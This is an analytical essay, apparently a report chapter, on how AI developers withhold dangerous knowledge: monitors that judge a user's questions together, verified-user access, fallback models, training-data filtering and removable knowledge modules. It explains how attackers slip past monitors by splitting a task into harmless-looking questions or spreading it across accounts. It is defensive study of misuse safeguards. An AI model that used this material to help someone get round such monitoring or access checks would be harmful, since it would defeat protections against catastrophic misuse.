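For now, leakage is probably more useful as a measurement than as a guarantee. A developer can give a weaker model a set of hazardous questions, let it question the guarded model, and record how much the weaker model's confidence in the right answers rises. This requires no assumptions about human attackers' beliefs and no search for the worst possible question. The result applies only to the questions and the weaker model tested, but it would show which subjects leak most under the guarded model's current refusals.

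## Withholding by user, by history of use, or by removing knowledge in training

A refusal trained into a model applies to every user, whatever that user has asked before, and it leaves the refused knowledge inside the model. A developer can change this by tracking what each user asks over time, giving some answers only to people it has checked, or keeping the knowledge out of the model altogether. Each option gives the defender in an interdiction model a different kind of block.

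### Detectors along the route

Stateful monitoring means judging a user's requests together, across conversations, rather than one at a time. An attacker gets answers as quickly as before, but every question carries some risk of exposing the project. A radiation detector on a road similarly catches smugglers without slowing traffic.

Operations researchers represent detectors with the maximum-reliability model. *New Solution Approaches for the Maximum-Reliability Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem* (Towle and Luedtke, 2017) studies a version in which an attacker crosses arc a unnoticed with probability rₐ, or with a smaller probability qₐ if the defender has put a sensor there. The crossings are independent, so the chance of completing a route unnoticed is the product of the chances on its arcs. The attacker takes the route with the highest product, and the defender places sensors, within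 a budget, to make that product as small as possible.

Taking logarithms turns this into the shortest-path model, as it did for the risk models that multiply the chances of each step. Each arc has length −ln rₐ, a sensor adds a delay of ln(rₐ/qₐ), and Israeli and Wood's methods apply unchanged. Suppose a route has two arcs, which an attacker crosses unnoticed with chances of 0.9 and 0.8. Their lengths are 0.11 and 0.22, and the chance of crossing both unnoticed is 0.72. A sensor that lowers the second chance to 0.2 lengthens the route by ln 4, or 1.39, and reduces the chance of crossing both unnoticed to 0.18.

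Towle and Luedtke point out that the step fails if a sensor is certain to catch the attacker, because zero has no finite logarithm. It also requires the defender to know the attacker's start and destination. A defender who doesn't know these tries to lower the average chance of success over all possible attackers, and averaging chances is different from averaging lengths. Suppose two attackers are equally likely, and the first gets through 90% of the time and the second 10%. One sensor would cut the first attacker's chance to 45%, and another would cut the second attacker's to 1%. The second sensor adds more length (2.30 against 0.69), but the first lowers the average chance more (by 22.5 percentage points against 4.5).

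Questions are the natural thing to count for a language model. If a monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each of an attacker's questions, the chance that n questions all pass is 0.99ⁿ.

| Questions asked | Chance that the monitor flags none |
|---|---|
| 12 | 89% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Brown and colleagues allowed twelve calls to the strong model for each harmful question in their experiments. A monitor this weak would miss most attackers who needed the answer to one such question but catch nearly all who needed answers to twenty-five.

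Proponents of monitoring for catastrophic misuse usually assume that an attacker would have to ask hundreds or thousands of questions, because a novice would need something like many hours of expert advice. That seems plausible for a model that only answers questions. The assumption becomes less reliable as models improve, because one excellent answer could replace dozens of mediocre ones, and an agent can carry out a long task after a single request. A monitor can still inspect the many steps an agent takes, so counting steps may make more sense than counting requests.

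The table also assumes that the flags are independent and that the attacker uses one account. Independence is doubtful, because a monitor that misclassifies an attacker's first question as coursework will probably misclassify the next one too. Suppose the monitor never flags half of all attackers and flags the other half's questions 2% of the time. The average flag rate is still 1% per question, but the chance that all 300 questions pass unflagged is now 50% rather than 5%.

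Monitors also flag honest users. If a monitor flags one honest question in 1,000, an honest user who asks 300 questions has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once. With 100,000 such users for every attacker, the monitor would flag about 26,000 honest people for each attacker it caught. A flag can therefore only start a closer check, and the defender's budget has to account for the reviewers' time and the users' loss of privacy.

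Monitoring a model differs from monitoring a road in two other ways. First, a border guard who finds a smuggler seizes the cargo, but a developer can't take back answers. If each question has a 1% chance of being flagged, the first flag comes on average at the hundredth question, when the attacker already has 99 answers. Second, a developer can place sensors only on its own service. Reading a textbook carries no risk of a flag, so an attacker who fears detection may choose a slower route that avoids the model, in which case monitoring delays the attacker without catching them.

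### How well monitors recognise a divided task

Brown and colleagues tested monitors on the narrower questions that their attacking model had produced. They counted questions as harmful if they came from the hazardous questions that strong models refuse, and as safe if they came from ordinary WMDP questions, which the same models answer. They scored each monitor by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

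Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small model built to screen requests, scored 0.60 on the narrower questions, barely better than guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After further training on a fifth of the examples, it scored 0.76 on the narrower questions and 0.89 on jailbreak prompts. This training favoured the defender, because a defender would rarely have so many labelled examples of an attacker's questions.

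The researchers then used a monitor to judge each user across multiple questions. It keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious questions, however old, and a second model reads them together to decide whether to block the user.

| Model that makes the decision | AUC on single questions | AUC on users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, after further training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

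The larger model was worse at judging single questions but gained much more from seeing them together. Similarly, in the defences for groups of agents, a history of questions helped GPT-5 but not a weaker model. Today's models are far stronger than Llama-3-70B, so a monitor built on one of them would probably do better.

An AUC of 0.86 means that a random honest user looks more suspicious than a random harmful one about 14% of the time. False alarms also rose considerably when only a small share of a harmful user's questions were harmful. But the honest users in this test were unusually hard to tell apart from attackers, because all their questions came from an exam on hazardous biology, which most real users don't ask about.

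The method works only if the developer can connect all of a person's questions to one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker may use several accounts. They argue that this takes effort and may itself look unusual, and they suggest stricter identity or payment checks. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, although Anthropic didn't specify in its report how the attackers spread their work across identities.

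A developer that wants to judge requests together also has to keep records of them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began requiring that all traffic on models of that class be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. One stated purpose was to defend against attacks spread across many requests. Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Some companies will still object to the retention, which is one drawback of monitoring.

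### Answers for verified users

Checking who users are would make monitoring more reliable and let a developer answer a question for one person but refuse it for another. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes such a system, in which the developer refuses borderline requests by default but lets verified users unlock them.

1. Experts sort sensitive subjects into categories by field and level of risk.
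2. The developer decides what a user must prove to enter each category. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, a middle category needs an identity check, and the highest needs a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, a classifier checks which category the text belongs to.
4. If the user lacks the right credential, the system refuses and names the verification required. In uncertain cases it can answer but keep closer records.

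In an interdiction model, verified users have arcs that other people lack. An attacker can try to become verified, so the network also needs an arc for obtaining a credential. Suppose the developer of the eight-arc network blocks b-t and c-t for everyone who isn't verified. An unverified attacker then needs 20 days, and a verified one needs 4. If a credential takes 10 days to obtain, the attacker's fastest route is to get one first, which takes 14 days in total. The blocks keep their full effect only if obtaining a credential takes at least 16 days. Someone who got a credential for honest reasons and later turns to misuse needs only 4 days.

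Checking users can save honest ones a lot of time. The 10,000 people together lose 5,000 hours when a model refuses to answer them. If 9,000 of them can pass a five-minute check and the other 1,000 can't, the total falls to 1,250 hours, and the 9,000 don't have to repeat the check for their next question. Wybitul puts the price of an ordinary identity check at under $2 per user.

Offering verification where a model would otherwise refuse has almost no downside, since users can ignore the offer and be no worse off. Requiring it where the model now answers freely is harder to justify, though this is what makes the system useful against decomposition attacks. Wybitul argues that the burden would be small even if a crude classifier triggered verification for every question about pathogens, because such questions make up only about 0.85% of queries. He compares this with the roughly 0.5% that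 existing classifiers refuse by mistake. But the overall percentage doesn't show how unevenly the burden would fall, since a laboratory that studies pathogens would have to deal with verification in almost every conversation, even if most users never noticed the system.

Wybitul acknowledges several weaknesses. Some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. Some credentials are hard to get, and a certificate that exists only in certain countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere. Classifiers make mistakes, and linking people's identities to their questions risks surveillance and leaks. The proposal also does not solve the mapping problem, because refusing by default protects only the subjects that someone has put in a category. A harmful answer assembled from uncategorised facts would get through. Wybitul has not tested the system as a whole.

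Developers could also ask users who want dual-use capabilities to submit a statement of intended use, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests. Universities similarly review researchers' plans for dual-use experiments. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes favouring people who defend computer systems, by using a classifier to recognise dual-use cybersecurity requests and answering them only for authorised users. Defenders could then use the strongest models to repair software flaws in the months before open-weight models catch up.

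Anthropic already varies safeguards by user on a small scale. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of Mythos 5's safeguards and restricted it to selected defenders of important software. It also planned to give a few biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards. In September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners.

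A developer can treat users differently only on the basis of facts it has checked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out everyone in June, not just the foreign nationals covered by the government's order, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

A developer that can't tell its users apart can still give them all a less useful answer. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

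In an interdiction model, falling back to an older model lengthens the arc to the time the step would take with that model, or with the attacker's best outside source if that is faster. Suppose a step takes 2 days with the newest model and 3 with the outside source. A refusal adds one day. If the older model would take 4 days, the attacker uses the outside source, so the fallback also adds one day, and honest users don't have to find another tool. If the older model would take 2.5 days, the fallback adds only half a day. A developer therefore loses no protection by falling back instead of refusing when the older model is no better for the attacker than what is available elsewhere.

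That makes fallback an attractive option for most dual-use subjects, provided the older model still refuses the plainly dangerous requests. Broad classifiers still do some harm, even with fallback. To release Fable 5 quickly, Anthropic had most biology and chemistry requests fall back to an older model, including many harmless ones. An update two months later cut the biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), mainly by letting Fable 5 answer everyday questions about health and education. Many requests about virology, toxicology and drug design still fell back, and Anthropic advised professional biologists not to rely on Fable 5 or 5.1 for research. The remaining fallbacks therefore mostly affected specialists, the people a verification programme would help most.

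Some of the excess is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, and calls this a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only harmless requests. This is like closing the streets around a bridge as well as the bridge, which allows for a slightly misplaced block but inconveniences the people who live on those streets. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around one safeguard, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the method in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary coding more often.

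### Removing a whole region

All of these measures leave the knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep it out by removing documents about dual-use biology from a model's training text. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a second classifier late in training to put harmless documents back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

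The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters in this way. The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions without answer options, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They also resisted relearning the material when trained on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Its effect quickly faded when the researchers trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

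In an interdiction model, filtering training data removes a whole region of the network rather than a few arcs. The defender needs to know which subjects the region contains, but not how the steps within it connect, so filtering also closes routes through the region that the defender hasn't listed. Unlike monitoring, identity checks and refusals, filtering keeps working after someone downloads the model. But it withholds the knowledge from everyone, including researchers whom the developer would willingly approve for access.

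Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt largely undoes the effect of filtering it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they could read the answer in the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

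O'Brien and colleagues reply that when an attacker can find the right text with a search tool, the model adds little, because the attacker could read the text unaided. That is probably true of simple facts, but it is less convincing for difficult material, because a model can explain a paper that a novice can't follow and apply it to the novice's problem. Filtering still makes the attacker find the right document first. This could take a long time if the knowledge is scattered across a field, but almost no time if one well-known article contains it.

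O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of the same weakness by running a filtered model and connecting it to a library of dual-use documents only for trusted users. The model would then have knowledge of the subject only in conversations with those users.

### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps, so serving both a virology laboratory and the general public would take two expensive training runs. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues published *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which describes a method meant to produce many versions of a model from one run, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

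1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general parameters and the virology module to predict the next word. The module always learns from the result. The general parameters learn from it only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module.
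3. When the model trains on ordinary text, a random module is sometimes active too, which teaches the general parameters to work with or without it.
4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, or keep it for users who need it.

The method builds on earlier ones, including selective gradient masking, in which text on a sensitive subject changes only the parameters reserved for that subject. One training run with four modules, each either on or off, gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, whereas filtering would need sixteen runs. The researchers tested four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which represented specialised code.

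They scored each model's skill at predicting a given kind of text by how much of a normal training run an ordinary model would need to match it. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it predicts as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a first test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it kept, and separately filtered models averaged 0.96. On one topic that both were supposed to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Neither score is near zero, because removing a topic removes only the knowledge specific to it, and a model can still predict much of a story on any topic from general knowledge of language.

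GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when the training data was badly labelled, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words without mistakes. With labels on only half the text, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. A filter lets unlabelled virology text into the model. In GRAM, a module that has already specialised in virology seems to absorb most of the knowledge in that text.

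Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and the relative gap in performance between having knowledge of a subject and lacking it widened as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms the larger models were better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A developer cares about what an attacker can do with the model, so the widening relative gap is only partly reassuring.

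Other results are also preliminary. The attempts to restore removed knowledge used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. The tests measured how well models predict text rather than what they help people do. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the training that turns such a model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

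If GRAM did work at full scale, it would suit access control well. A verified laboratory could have virology without cybersecurity, and someone who got past a refusal would get little of the withheld knowledge. GRAM would still block whole subjects rather than individual steps. More modules would allow finer choices, and with twenty topics in the children's stories the separation weakened only modestly. But some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can remove it cleanly. And when the danger comes from combining ordinary subjects, as with the collector's two facts about chalk, there is no separate region to remove.

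### Spending the budget on physical steps

Like refusals, all these measures affect only one developer's models. Many dangerous projects also need materials, equipment or a place to work, and a supplier who checks buyers delays every attacker, whichever model or textbook they learned from. In network terms, the check is on an arc that all the alternative sources of knowledge lead to. Society might therefore delay attackers more by putting its effort into such checks.

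The difference between a model's refusal and a purchasing check grows over time. Suppose a step would take at least 93 days longer with textbooks than with a model's help, and an open-weight model can help with it 93 days after the first closed model can. If attackers are equally likely to reach the step on any day of the first year, a refusal delays them by at most 12 days on average that year, and not at all in later years. A purchasing check that adds 30 days does so every year, as long as all other suppliers also carry out the check.

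The evidence on knowledge and practice also supports physical controls. The 2009 study of a secret weapons project treated the basics of design as public and materials as the main difficulty. In the laboratory trial with novices, language models gave at most modest help with hands-on work. Wybitul notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists precursors as well as finished compounds, so governments have some experience of deciding which ingredients to control. A check on purchases interrupts the people who buy a particular item, who are usually far fewer than those who ask about the subject.

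However, a developer can't simply move its budget to physical controls. Answering more questions makes its model more useful but doesn't fund inspectors, and the developer has no authority over suppliers. It can fund or lobby for better controls, but governments would have to enforce them. Fraud and many cyberattacks also require no scarce material that could be controlled. A physical step may get shorter if models help people find substitutes or manage with simpler equipment. If a dangerous project became cheap, quick and possible with household goods, inspectors would have little left to check.

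Where physical controls work, they change which refusals are worthwhile. An attacker who has to wait a long time for a licence can study in the meantime, so a refusal that only forces them to read more may no longer delay the project. A refusal to help with problems that appear after the materials arrive would still delay it, because the attacker can't diagnose a failed experiment before running it.
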